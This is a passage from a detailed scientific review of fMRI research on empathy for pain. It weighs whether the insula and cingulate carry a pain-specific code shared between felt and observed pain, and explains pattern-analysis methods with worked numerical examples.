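The response was quick and fairly hostile. Tal Yarkoni, who built Neurosynth, published a long critique online, *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*. Lieberman and Eisenberger answered on Lieberman's blog. Yarkoni (2015) replied again in *Still not selective*, maintaining that nothing in Neurosynth supported any of their major conclusions. In 2016, Wager, Atlas, Yarkoni and seven colleagues made three main objections in a formal letter, *Pain in the ACC?*.

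One problem was that Neurosynth records which terms appear often in a paper, and these may not match what the participants were doing. "Salience" has several meanings, and researchers who study it may never use the word, while "pain" is much less ambiguous. A region could therefore look more closely tied to pain than to salience just because pain researchers use more consistent vocabulary.

Wager and colleagues also objected to the statistics. Lieberman and Eisenberger had compared Z-scores, which measure how confident one can be that an association exists. In a database of more than 10,000 studies, even a modest association can have a very high Z-score. Lieberman and Eisenberger had also reported probabilities, but they calculated them with a prior of 0.50 for every word, as though half of all imaging studies were about pain. They acknowledged that a value of 0.82, for example, does not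 mean an 82% chance that the activity came from a pain study. In their data, 410 of 10,903 studies, or just under 4%, used the word "pain". Using that share as the prior lowers the probability from 82% to about 15%.

Wager's team got a similar figure by reading titles and abstracts. They took one of the points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found highly selective for pain and classified the first 240 of the 647 studies that reported activity near it. Of those 240, 12% were about pain, half were about cognition, and 20% were about social or emotional processes.

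Their last objection was that no single word could describe the function of a region with roughly 550 million neurons, only a small minority of which respond to pain.

Both sides can be partly right. If about 4% of all studies concern pain and 12% of those with activity at this point in the cingulate do, activity there roughly triples the chance that a study is about pain. The comparison is rough, since one figure comes from counting words and the other from reading abstracts. So this part of the cingulate may well have a statistical preference for pain, and Krishnan and colleagues, who include Wager, accept that possibility. But "selective" is far too strong a word, because anyone who guessed "pain" every time this area was active would be wrong in about seven cases out of eight.

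Papers on empathy for pain use the word "pain" often, so sorting studies by word counts would probably group them with studies of burns and shocks. If so, some of the evidence that the cingulate is selective for pain comes from people who were only watching others in pain. Using that selectivity to argue that the watchers' cingulate activity represents pain would then be circular.

### The insula, and people who cannot feel pain

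Kwon and colleagues provide better evidence about the insula than word counts do. They obtained individual brain maps from 540 participants in 36 studies, divided evenly among pain, appetitive processes such as responses to rewards, unpleasant experiences without bodily pain, and cognitive control, such as holding information in memory. Each category contained three different types of task, so that a region would count as responding to pain only if it responded to several kinds of pain.

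Pain activated the insula as a whole more than any of the other three categories did, about twice as much as the appetitive tasks and four times as much as the unpleasant ones. The researchers then removed this overall difference to see which parts of the insula responded relatively strongly to each category. Of 6,012 voxels, 320 in the middle and posterior insula responded to pain and showed evidence of no response to the other three categories. Another 120, in the upper part of the anterior insula on both sides, responded to all four. The main pattern held up in separate data from 608 people.

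The anterior insula is where first-hand and vicarious pain overlap most reliably, but it is also the least selective part of the insula. Because it responds to burns, cash prizes and memory tests, it will very likely respond to a photograph of a crushed finger too. None of the study's four categories was specifically vicarious pain, so the study does not directly test whether seeing someone else in pain activates the pain-selective voxels. If it does, the middle insula region that Timmers and colleagues identified would be the obvious place to look for that activity.

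Researchers often call the regions that respond to painful stimuli the "pain matrix". One way to test whether this response is specific to pain is to look for it in someone who has no pain. Salomons and colleagues (2016) reported pain-matrix responses in people born unable to feel pain. Krishnan and colleagues cite the result as evidence that even the parts of the cingulate thought to encode pain can be active in such people. In *Research progress on the mechanisms of pain empathy*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) still use the term for the network responsible for experiencing pain, though they say that vicarious pain shares only part of it.

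Those responses occurred without felt pain. They might have reflected the force of the stimulus, or the fact that something sudden had happened to the body. People with this condition are very rare, so the details should be treated with caution. The same activity may still play a part in pain for everyone else, but the result shows that it is not sufficient for pain. If a person can have a pain-matrix response to a stimulus on their own skin without being in pain, a similar response to a stimulus on someone else's skin is weak evidence that they share that person's pain.

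### The defence of shared networks in 2025

Tania Singer's review *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, published in the *Annals of the New York Academy of Sciences*, restates the case for shared networks. Besides pain, it covers early imaging studies that found common activity for feeling and observing disgust, for pleasant and unpleasant tastes, and for being touched and seeing someone touched. Singer concludes from these findings that there is no single empathy network and that the regions involved depend on which emotion the observer shares. For pain, Singer keeps the "affective but not sensory" reading of the couples experiment, despite the somatosensory activity in picture-based studies. The review also cites meta-analyses that find the same core network whether the suffering person is in the room, in a video, in a story or only imagined.

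That core network is clearly reliable. But if the regions involved depended closely on the emotion, Timmers and colleagues should have found a larger difference between empathy for pain and empathy for other negative states. The results for the middle insula give Singer's view some support, while those for the anterior insula and left midcingulate give it much less.

The review's more interesting evidence comes from a training study in which participants practised empathy and later compassion, which Singer defines as concern for a suffering person without feeling the same emotion. After the empathy training, videos of strong emotion made participants feel worse than before, and activity in the anterior insula and the cingulate increased. After the compassion training, their negative feelings returned to the original level and their positive feelings rose, as did activity in a different set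 of regions, including the medial orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead. The core network therefore seems to be more active when people take on another's distress than when they feel concern for them, which is hard to explain if the network responds only to how striking a video is.

This result, however, is about distress in general. Viewers who feel worse after an upsetting video may share the sufferer's emotion or may be upset in a different way, and the anterior insula would probably be active in either case. The most defensible version of Singer's position is that observers share something unpleasant with the person they are watching. Lamm, Decety and Singer's "global feeling states" would fit that description. Pain would be one of several such states, and the overlapping activity would not distinguish it from the others.

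## How pattern analysis tests for a shared code

Pattern analysis uses the arrangement of strong and weak signals across a region's voxels, so it can separate two conditions whose activations overlap on a map. Peelen and Downing (2007) proposed the method for interpreting such overlap in *Using multi-voxel pattern analysis of fMRI data to interpret overlapping functional activations*. For example, visual motion, object shape and the shape of the human body activate overlapping areas towards the side and back of the brain, but *Functional magnetic resonance imaging investigation of overlapping lateral occipitotemporal activations* (Peelen, 2007) found that they produced three relatively independent patterns across the voxels there.

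### Training a predictor and testing it

The analysis starts with the same data as an activation map, an estimate of each voxel's activity in each condition, such as strong heat or a picture of a mild injury. Researchers give a computer these estimates along with the correct answers, which may be labels ("pain" or "no pain") or the participants' ratings. The computer then calculates a weight for each voxel, together called the weight map, so that the weighted sum of activity comes as close as possible to the correct answers.

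To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each voxel's activity by its weight and adds up the results. Mathematicians call this sum a dot product:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the activity in the first voxel, w₁ is its weight, and n is the number of voxels. Li, Racey and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can the neural representation of physical pain predict empathy for pain* that this reduces a whole pattern to a single number per person and condition, which researchers can analyse with ordinary statistics. A signature is a weight map that one team has trained and published, and that others apply unchanged to their own scans.

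A scan may have more than 100,000 voxels, while a study may have only a few dozen participants. Countless weight maps can then fit the training data perfectly, most of them by fitting noise, so a map should be judged only on data held out from training. To predict ratings of observed pain, Krishnan and colleagues trained a map on 29 of 30 participants, computed scores for the remaining person, and repeated this for each participant. Other teams train a separate map for each participant and test it on scans held out from that person. These individual maps have far less training data, but they can use finer detail than a map trained across people, which can detect only patterns that are similar across brains.

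Researchers usually measure accuracy with a forced choice between two scores from the same person. The predictor is right if strong heat scores higher than mild heat, and guessing would be right half the time. This avoids using one cut-off for everyone, which would be unfair because people use rating scales differently and scanners differ in the size of the signals they record. But even a tiny difference in the right direction counts as a success, so 100% accuracy does not mean that the score tracks pain closely.

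Cross-prediction adds a step in which researchers take weights trained on a person's own pain and apply them, unchanged, to scans of observed pain. Then they do the reverse. *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) reviews the method across many fields. In one example, a computer trained on brain activity from people looking at the letters X and O could identify which letter people were imagining.

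The two directions of training and testing can give different results. In another experiment that Kaplan and colleagues describe, a predictor trained on imagined hand actions correctly classified performed ones, but training on performed actions did not work for classifying imagined ones. They recommend reporting both directions, since a team that reports only one could pick the better result.

### An example with four voxels

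Suppose a region has only four voxels. Compared with a harmless condition, feeling pain raises their activity by 3, 1, 3 and 1, and seeing someone else in pain raises it by 1, 3, 1 and 3. Every voxel is active in both conditions and the average rise is 2 in both, so an activation map would show complete overlap.

If training on own pain produces the weights (1, −1, 1, −1), own pain scores 3 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 4, observed pain scores 1 − 3 + 1 − 3 = −4, and the harmless condition scores 0. The predictor classifies own pain correctly, but it scores a harmless picture higher than a painful one and so labels the harmless picture as the painful one. With the weights (1, 1, 1, 1), own and observed pain both score 8, and cross-prediction is perfect.

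| Condition | Activity | Average | Score with (1, −1, 1, −1) | Score with (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own pain | (3, 1, 3, 1) | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Observed pain | (1, 3, 1, 3) | 2 | −4 | 8 |
| Disgust | (3, 1, 3, 1) | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The same brain activity therefore passes or fails the test depending on the weights. Equal weights add up the activity in the region, so a success with them adds nothing to what researchers could already see in an activation map. Researchers can prevent this by subtracting each pattern's average before training. That turns own pain into (1, −1, 1, −1) and observed pain into (−1, 1, −1, 1), and equal weights then score both at 0. In *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, Guassi Moreira and Silvers (2025) warn that overall amplitude can create the illusion of a rich code, and that removing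 it is harder than it sounds. Some teams subtract the average across voxels, some subtract the average within each condition, and some do both. The choice changes what a result means.

The last row of the table shows a different problem, because disgust has the same pattern as own pain. A predictor trained on own pain therefore responds just as strongly to disgust. If observed pain had also been (3, 1, 3, 1), cross-prediction would have succeeded with either set of weights, but this would not have established a shared code for pain, because disgust has the same pattern too. The pattern might represent unpleasantness or an urge to pull away, and only a test on something unpleasant but painless would reveal that it was not specific to pain.

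### Comparing two weight maps

Researchers can also train one map on people's own pain and another on pain they observe in others, then correlate the two sets of weights across voxels. A correlation of 1 means the weights rise and fall together, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one set rises as the other falls.

A correlation near zero between two weight maps is easy to overinterpret, because a weight map does not show where the brain is active. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) illustrate this with two recording channels in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. The first channel picks up the brain signal of interest plus a strong heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first best recovers the signal, so the weights are 1 and −1. The second channel's weight is therefore as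 large as the first's, even though it contains none of the signal.

In their next example, the first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the experimental condition, and the second has almost none (0.04). Yet the best predictor gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, which raises the correlation to 0.92. They warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

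Two of the four voxels have negative weights, even though own pain increases activity in all of them. Negative weights can help if activity in all four also rises and falls together from scan to scan, perhaps with the person's breathing. Adding the activity of two voxels and subtracting that of the other two cancels this common fluctuation.

The two weight maps could be uncorrelated even if observed pain and own pain produced exactly the same activity. For example, observed pain might also produce (3, 1, 3, 1), but with independent noise in each voxel in this session, with variances of 1.5, 0.5, 3 and 1. The best weight for each voxel is then its signal divided by its noise variance, which gives (2, 2, 1, 1). The correlation between (2, 2, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) is zero.

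Cross-prediction would do better here, at least in one direction. The weights from own pain give observed pain a score of 4, clearly above the harmless condition. The weights from observed pain (2, 2, 1, 1) are all positive, so in the own-pain session they would add up the common fluctuation instead of cancelling it, and the noise might hide the signal. A predictor can therefore transfer in only one direction even when the underlying activity is identical.

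Haufe and colleagues derive a way to convert weights back into a pattern of activity:

a = Σw ÷ σ²

Here w is the weight map, Σ is the table of how much each pair of voxels varies together, and σ² is the variance of the score. In effect, the formula measures how closely each voxel's activity follows the predictor's score. The weights are certain to have the same arrangement as the activity only if the voxels vary independently and by equal amounts, which is rare in real brain data. Researchers still use the conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for example, applies it and notes that raw weights often fall on sources with no relevant signal. Studies that compare own and observed pain should ideally report both the converted patterns and the weights.

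### Comparing tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis does not use weights. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe it as characterising a representation by the distances between the patterns that a set of stimuli produces. Researchers measure how different each pair of patterns is, put the results in a table, do the same for a second set of patterns, and correlate the two tables. Guassi Moreira and Silvers compare this to asking whether the layout of Madison, Wisconsin, is similar to that of São Paulo. The cities differ greatly in size, but one can check whether places that are close together in one, such as city hall and the art museum, are also close in the other.

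The method needs more than two conditions. Suppose that a person's own burn produces the pattern (3, 1, 3, 1), a cut (3, 1, 1, 1) and an electric shock (1, 1, 1, 3). If we add up the differences voxel by voxel, the burn is 2 units from the cut and 6 from the shock, and the cut is 4 from the shock. Suppose also that seeing each injury happen to someone else produces the same pattern with neighbouring voxels swapped, so the burn gives (1, 3, 1, 3), the cut (1, 3, 1, 1) and the shock (1, 1, 3, 1). The distances are again 2, 6 and 4, so the two tables of distances match. But the weights (1, −1, 1, −1), which gave a person's own burn a score of 4, give the observed burn a score of −4.

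Matching tables show that the brain organises the two sets of experiences in a similar way, but not that it uses the same voxels for them. This is often an advantage, because researchers can compare brains whose voxels they can't match. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, cite work that found similar tables for humans and monkeys looking at the same objects. For empathy, however, the claim is usually that observers reuse their own response to pain, and a similar table in different voxels would be weak support for it. The tables might match just because burns are the most alarming of the three injuries, whoever suffers them.

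A more direct version of the test compares activity patterns between one's own pain and someone else's. If the brain reuses a code for burns, the pattern for one's own burn should resemble the pattern for someone else's burn more than it resembles the pattern for someone else's cut. This comparison requires using the same voxels in both conditions, and it tests whether the common pattern contains any detail about the injury.

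### Successful cross-prediction without a common code for pain

Cross-prediction can succeed because of any difference between painful and harmless trials that occurs in both conditions. Kaplan and colleagues give the example of two objects that people either see or hear. If one object attracts more attention in both cases, a computer can tell the two apart from activity related to attention, even if the brain has no common representation of the objects. Painful heat and pictures of injuries both attract attention and cause arousal, so a predictor trained on one could easily work on the other for these reasons alone.

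The experiment's design can add a signal common to felt and observed pain. If a red square always appears before severe pain, both for the participant and for the person in the picture, the predictor may learn to recognise the brain's response to red squares. Krishnan and colleagues also used warning cues, but paired each cue with every level of heat or injury, so the cue did not predict what would follow. Ratings can cause a similar problem if people always move a pointer further for worse pain and the analysis does not separate the effect of that movement from the effect of pain.

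One safeguard is to use more than two categories that differ in several ways. Attention might explain why a predictor can tell pain from no pain in both conditions. If the observed injuries are equally severe, attention is much less likely to explain why a predictor trained on pain in a person's own hand and foot can also tell observed hand injuries from observed foot injuries. Even then, the predictor might distinguish which limb people were thinking about rather than anything specific to pain.

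Even if two patterns match perfectly, different neurons may produce them, because a predictor cannot distinguish separate groups of neurons within the same voxels. Soto and Narasiwodeyar (2023), in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*, draw on a theory of how neural activity becomes an imaging signal and conclude that cross-prediction tests are prone to false positives. A study may find the same code in two contexts because the indirect measurement has hidden the difference. Successful cross-prediction therefore supports the claim of a common pattern but only suggests that the same neurons are involved.

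### Failed cross-prediction despite a common code

Failed cross-prediction is weak evidence for different patterns unless each predictor works on the kind of data it was trained on. Kaplan and colleagues call the best within-condition accuracy a "soft ceiling" for cross-prediction. Suppose one predictor identifies own pain 90% of the time, another identifies observed pain 55% of the time, and cross-prediction reaches 52%. The region's activity provided almost no usable information about observed pain, so there was little to transfer. If both predictors reached 90% and cross-prediction stayed at 52%, the result would be evidence for different patterns. If cross-prediction instead reached 60%, it might be statistically significant, but most of what distinguishes pain from no pain in each condition would still have failed to transfer.

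Small samples make weak transfer hard to detect. With 28 people and one forced choice per person, the predictor has to be right for at least 20 of them (71%) to beat chance at the usual threshold. If its true accuracy were 60%, a study of that size would reach the threshold only about one time in seven. A result reported as "at chance" is therefore compatible with a modest amount of shared information.

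The two kinds of pain may also differ in ways unrelated to who is in pain. Heat builds up over several seconds, while a picture appears all at once. Li and colleagues note that some studies compare pictures of injuries with harmless pictures, whereas others use only painful pictures and predict how bad each one seems. A pattern that tracks only whether pain is present may transfer in the first design but not in the second. Krishnan and colleagues heated participants' left limbs but showed injuries to right limbs, so they also had to test a mirror image of one of their weight maps.

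The choice of voxels can also hide a common code. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the voxels that best distinguish objects by sight may be useless for distinguishing them by touch, while other voxels work only moderately well for both. A predictor trained only on sight will rely on the first set and may ignore the second, although only the second carries information that could transfer to touch. Many training methods make this worse because they are designed to shrink the weights of less useful voxels.

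Research on hand actions shows how fragile a negative result can be. In 2008, Dinstein and colleagues had people perform and watch the gestures from rock, paper, scissors. In one part of the parietal lobe, predictors could identify both performed and watched gestures, but a predictor trained on one failed on the other. This is what one would expect if the region contained a mixture of separate groups of neurons for performing and watching. Two years later, Oosterhof and colleagues did find transfer between performed and watched actions in the same part of the brain. They had grouped voxels that were neighbours along the folded surface of the cortex, rather than voxels within a sphere, and Kaplan and colleagues think this may explain the difference.

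Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that training on one kind of pain and testing on the other may not be the most sensitive way to find a common code. A predictor optimised for that purpose would be trained on both kinds of pain together, which would give more weight to voxels that were informative about both. But this would also give more weight to any voxels whose activity reflected attention or arousal, so researchers would need to test the predictor on disgusting, frightening and merely surprising events before concluding that the common pattern represented pain.

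## Pattern studies that found common codes in the insula and cingulate

### Felt and seen pain in a hand

Corradi Dell'Acqua, Hofstetter and Vuilleumier (2011), in *Felt and Seen Pain Evoke the Same Local Patterns of Cortical Activity*, scanned 28 women to look for a pattern of brain activity common to felt and seen pain. The women felt painful heat on one hand and, in another part of the experiment, saw pictures of other people's hands in pain. Their task during the pictures had nothing to do with pain, so a common pattern is unlikely to come from the effort of judging how much something hurts.

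In a search of the whole brain, the pattern for seen pain resembled the pattern for felt pain only in the left and right anterior insula. Analyses limited to particular regions also found a resemblance in the right middle insula and the midcingulate.

Some of the pictures were unpleasant but showed nobody in pain. In the anterior insula, the pattern for a woman's own pain also resembled the pattern for these pictures, so the match there was not specific to pain. In *Fine-grained analysis of shared neural circuits between perceived and observed pain*, a commentary on the experiment, Valentini and Koch (2012) pointed out that the middle insula and midcingulate seemed to share information about pain in particular, and the anterior insula did not. The experimenters' title refers to pain, but their conclusion was about "aversive events", a much wider category.

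A resemblance between two patterns can be statistically reliable but very slight. Krishnan and colleagues later objected that nobody had shown that these shared patterns track pain with a large effect. A follow-up experiment gives a better idea of how large the effect is.

### Shocks, bitter liquids and unfair offers

Corradi-Dell'Acqua, Tusche and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-modal representations of first-hand and vicarious pain, disgust and fairness*, scanned 19 women, each with a friend sitting beside the scanner with eyes covered. An arrow showed the participant whether she or her friend was about to get a shock on the wrist, and whether it would hurt. In a second task, one of them instead received half a millilitre of liquid on the tongue, which either was disgustingly salty or bitter or tasted much like saliva. In a third, a stranger proposed how to split €10 with the participant or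 her friend. The participant accepted or refused the offer, and if she refused, nobody got any money.

The researchers adjusted the shocks and bitter drinks to be about equally unpleasant for each woman. The women also rated their friend's shocks as no less unpleasant than their own. If the anterior insula codes unpleasantness, a predictor trained on one of these events should work on all the others. If it codes pain, a predictor trained on a woman's own shocks should work on her friend's shocks but not on her friend's bitter drinks.

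Each predictor used 81 voxels from one region, which the researchers had located in a separate scan of the same person at rest. Before training, they removed differences in average activity between conditions. They measured success as d′ ("d-prime"), a score from signal detection theory that is 0 for guessing. For a predictor that favours neither answer, a d′ of 1 means about 69% correct and a d′ of 0.2 means about 54%.

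| Trained and tested on | Left anterior insula | Right anterior insula | Midcingulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own pain only | 0.98 | 1.29 | 1.61 |
| Friend's pain only | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Own pain and friend's pain | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Own pain and friend's disgust | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Own pain and own disgust | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| Own pain and unfair offers | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.44 |

All these values are above chance except the four in the lower rows for the right anterior insula. So in the left anterior insula and the midcingulate, part of the pattern for a woman's own pain carried over to her friend's pain. The effect in the left insula was small, since a d′ of 0.21 amounts to about 35 correct trials out of 64, where guessing would give 32. But single trials are noisy, and even a predictor trained on the friend's pain got only about 60% of those trials right, so little transfer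 could be expected.

The third and fourth rows make a more informative comparison. In both regions, the pattern for own pain transferred better to the friend's disgust than to the friend's pain. The difference may be due to chance, but a pain code should produce the opposite result. Even in a region that coded unpleasantness and had a weaker pain code as well, own pain should transfer somewhat better to the friend's pain.

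Unfair offers also shared a pattern with bitter liquids and with shocks, to a similar degree. If the insula responded to unfairness because people find it disgusting, as had been suggested, unfair offers should have shared a pattern with the liquids but not with the shocks.

The arrows could explain part of the transfer. A dark arrow signaled a painful shock or a nasty taste, and a light arrow signaled a harmless one, regardless of who would receive it. The analysis of both tasks included the two seconds when the arrow was on the screen, so a predictor could have learned the response to a dark arrow or to the alarm it caused. The arrows can't explain all of the transfer, because those shown before the money offers were all equally bright and the analysis of the offers excluded them.

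The events were all arousing and hard to ignore as well as unpleasant, so the common code could reflect any of these properties. Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment had no arousing but pleasant event to separate these possibilities. The alternatives are worth taking seriously because Kwon and colleagues found parts of the anterior insula that responded to rewards and memory tasks as well as to pain.

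In the right anterior insula, by contrast, predictors could detect pain, disgust and unfairness when the researchers trained and tested them on the same kind of event, but the patterns mostly failed to transfer. The researchers infer that this region codes what kind of event is happening and to whom. The evidence that it codes the kind of event is fairly good, because transfer between own pain and own disgust had a d′ of 0.02, which is close to zero and significantly lower than in the other two regions.

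The evidence that the patterns depend on who has the experience is less clear. In the right insula, a predictor trained on the friend's trials detected the friend's pain and disgust better than one trained on a woman's own trials. But the three regions did not differ significantly in how well a predictor trained on a woman's own pain detected her friend's pain, and one transfer between people did succeed in the right insula, oddly between a woman's own disgust and her friend's pain. The 2011 experiment also found matching patterns in both the left and right anterior insula. The shocks went to the left wrist, which sends its signals mainly to the right half of the brain, and this might have made the right insula more involved in sensation. But tastes and money offers, which do not involve one particular side of the body, showed the same difference between left and right.

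Tania Singer, who led the couples experiment, co-wrote this study, and its conclusion is narrower than her earlier statements. Observers do reactivate part of their response to their own unpleasant experiences, but that part doesn't seem to contain anything specific to pain or taste. On this account, a woman whose friend gets a shock represents it as bad, as she would a bad taste or an unfair offer. This is still a form of sharing, and perhaps an important one, but it isn't a shared code for pain.

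The regions chosen for this experiment did not include the middle insula, where the 2011 results had left some room for a pain-specific pattern.

### Injured limbs and pained faces

Zhou and colleagues examined that region in a much larger sample of 238 young adults in China. The participants' only task in the scanner was to look attentively at two sets of pictures. One set showed hands and feet in everyday accidents, such as a knife cutting a finger, along with harmless versions in which the knife cut vegetables. The other showed actors with pained or neutral faces.

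The team first trained a separate whole-brain predictor for each set of pictures. In a forced choice, the limb predictor correctly identified the injured limbs for 96% of new participants, and the face predictor identified the pained faces for 88%. When each was tested on the other set, accuracy fell to 69% for the limb predictor and 78% for the face predictor. Brain responses to the two kinds of picture therefore have something in common, but much is specific to each.

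Voxels in the middle insula on both sides, the left putamen (a structure deep in the brain) and part of the left parietal lobe contributed reliably to both predictors. No voxels in the cingulate did. Predictors limited to the middle insula were less accurate than those using the whole brain, at 71% for limbs and 60% for faces. But the one trained on limbs reached 61% on faces, which is as good as the one trained on faces.

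They then trained a general predictor, their version of the Vicarious Pain Signature, on both sets together. It identified injured limbs for 95% of participants and pained faces for 87%.

Training on two kinds of picture changes which voxels a predictor relies on most. Suppose that pictures of injured limbs raise the activity of voxel A by 2 and pictures of pained faces do not affect it, perhaps because it responds to blades near skin. Voxel B rises by 2 for faces and not at all for limbs, and voxel C rises by 1.5 for both. If all three are equally noisy, a predictor trained on limbs will rely most on A, and one trained on faces will rely most on B. For a predictor trained on both together, the average rises are 1, 1 and 1.5, so C gets the largest weight. Training on both sets therefore reduces the influence of visual details found in only one of them and keeps the response they share.

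C might respond to someone being in pain, or only to how alarming the sight is. A separate group of raters found both the injured limbs and the pained faces more unpleasant and more arousing than their harmless versions. Pooling the two sets does not remove that difference.

### Whether the common pattern is specific to pain

To deal with this, Zhou and colleagues showed almost all the same people a third set of unpleasant, arousing pictures that contained no pain, along with neutral ones. A separate group rated the unpleasant pictures as slightly more arousing than the injured limbs, clearly more arousing than the pained faces, and more unpleasant than either. A predictor that tracked only arousal or unpleasantness should therefore have done at least as well on these pictures as on the pictures of pain.

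The general predictor identified the painless unpleasant pictures for 59% of participants, far below the earlier 95% and 87%. This was still significantly better than chance, so the whole-brain pattern is not purely about pain. The predictors limited to the middle insula identified the pictures for 56% of participants, which was not significantly better than chance, and the team took this as a sign that the representation there is specific to pain.

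This is reasonably convincing for injured limbs, because 71% is well above 56%. For pained faces the comparison is between 60% and 56%, a difference of about ten people in a sample of 238. Only one of the two results was statistically significant, but that is a poor reason to think they differ.

At a reviewer's request, the team also ran the test in reverse, training a predictor on the unpleasant pictures without pain. Using the whole brain, it identified injured limbs for 70% of participants, not far below the 78% for the predictor trained on pained faces. Much of the difference between a cut finger and a cut vegetable can evidently be learned from pictures with no pain in them. In the middle insula, however, the same kind of predictor did no better than chance on faces and worse than chance on limbs. This is stronger evidence for a pain-specific pattern there than the 56% result.

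In comments that *eLife* published alongside Zhou and colleagues' paper, the reviewers' main reservation was that the sets of pictures differed in too many ways. A harmless limb picture still has a knife in it, and a viewer might think the hand had a narrow escape, while a neutral face contains nothing threatening. The painless unpleasant pictures showed many kinds of scenes, so the brain's response may have varied more from picture to picture, which would make them harder to classify for reasons unrelated to pain. One reviewer suggested a cleaner test that compared pained faces with faces showing other emotions of equal arousal.

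The team did not run that test. They replied that the predictor trained on their painless pictures had also worked on another laboratory's data, with 92% accuracy in 182 people. They argued that the pictures therefore can't have been too varied to produce a usable pattern. This is a fair answer to the worry about noise, but it doesn't rule out a reviewer's suggestion that the middle insula responds to emotional expressions in general, at least for the pictures of faces.

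The reviewers also asked why the paper concentrated on the middle insula when activity common to both sets of pictures extended further along the insula, and they suggested testing the front and back parts in the same way. The team declined because this would have required many more statistical tests, so their data do not establish that the middle insula is more specific to pain than the anterior insula is. The evidence for a difference comes mostly from other studies. Zhou and colleagues cite work in which electrical stimulation of the middle insula, but not the anterior insula, made patients feel pain, and the voxels that Kwon and colleagues found to be selective for pain were in the middle and posterior insula.

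### Predicting heat pain from pictures

To test the general predictor on people's own pain, Zhou and colleagues applied it, without retraining, to scans from an earlier experiment in which 33 other people felt heat on the forearm at six temperatures, from 44.3 to 49.3°C. Its scores were higher for the two highest temperatures than for the two lowest in 94% of people, and they correlated with how much pain people reported (r = 0.51). For the part of the predictor in the middle insula, the figures were 88% and 0.44.

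These figures are impressive for a predictor trained on photographs and tested in different people on a different scanner. Unpleasantness alone does not seem to explain them, because scores from the predictor trained on painless pictures barely correlated with the heat (0.10).

Within the middle insula, the general predictor reached 88% on heat, which is odd because the predictors trained separately on limbs and faces reached only 71% and 60% on the pictures they were trained to recognise. One likely reason is that heat produces a much stronger response there, since this part of the insula receives pain signals from the body. The team do not appear to have removed the region's average from the heat scans first. If the positive weights outweigh the negative ones, anything that strongly activates the middle insula will get a high score, whatever the pattern. Corradi-Dell'Acqua's team removed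 average differences before training, so their much weaker transfer is a cleaner result in this respect.

In the manuscript they first submitted, Zhou and colleagues wrote that predicting felt pain "does not imply" that felt and observed pain share a representation. A reviewer complained that this played down the paper's most interesting finding, and the published version describes it as an association.

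If observers understand another's pain by reusing their own, the most direct test is to train a model on felt pain and apply it to observed pain. Zhou and colleagues report only the reverse test. In the 2016 experiment, the researchers trained in both directions but combined the results into a single d′, so one direction could account for most of the transfer. The 2011 paper's main result is a similarity between patterns, which has no direction. Krishnan and colleagues tested each direction separately in the anterior insula and midcingulate and found no significant transfer in either.

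Krishnan's team also published a Vicarious Pain Signature, whose weights have a correlation of only 0.04 with those of the other map of that name. Weight maps can differ even when the underlying activity is the same, but these two also respond differently. Unlike the other map, Krishnan's does not respond to the intensity of a person's own pain.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that Krishnan's team may have missed the transfer because their sample was small. To test this, they drew random groups of 40 from their own participants, matching the amount of data Krishnan's team had, and trained a new predictor on the injured limbs for each group. About 10% of these predictors failed to predict the temperature of the heat, and about 20% failed to predict the pain ratings. Zhou's team read this as partial support for the explanation, but it seems closer to evidence against it, since at least four out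 of five samples of that size would have found the transfer.

A more plausible explanation is that the predictors learned different things. Krishnan's participants saw only painful pictures and rated how much each injury would hurt if it happened to them, so the predictor had to distinguish worse injuries from milder ones. Zhou's participants watched without rating anything, and the predictor only had to distinguish pain from no pain, which is easier. A general sense of threat would also help much more with that distinction.

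## Whole-brain signatures that separate felt from observed pain

Zhou and colleagues built their signature from pictures and then tested it on heat. Krishnan and colleagues instead started with the Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS) from Tor Wager's laboratory, which already predicted first-hand pain well, and tested whether it responded to pictures of injuries.

### How the Neurologic Pain Signature works

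In *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain* (2013), Wager, Atlas and colleagues wanted a measure of pain for people who cannot describe it, such as infants and barely conscious patients. They heated the left forearms of 20 healthy volunteers for ten seconds at a time, at four temperatures adjusted to each person. These ranged from harmless warmth, at about 41°C, to heat that the person rated 7 on a 9-point scale, at about 47°C.

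To turn the scans into a weight map, the team first grouped voxels whose activity rises and falls together into a smaller number of components. They kept only the components that helped predict the ratings, then converted the result back into one weight per voxel. They used only regions that Neurosynth links to the word "pain", so the NPS is not strictly a whole-brain map. As *The neurologic pain signature responds to nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory treatment vs placebo* points out, activity outside those regions doesn't count towards the score. The regions with reliable positive weights include the thalamus, the secondary somatosensory cortex, the midcingulate, and the anterior and posterior insula.

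In people held out of training, the predicted ratings were off by about one point on average. Every person's score was higher during painful heat than when they felt warmth, waited for the heat, or remembered it. The same weights also worked in 33 new people on a different scanner, where the scores followed reported pain (r = 0.73) slightly more closely than they followed temperature (0.65). In another 21 people, the opioid painkiller remifentanil cut the response by about half at its peak, whether or not they knew they were getting it.

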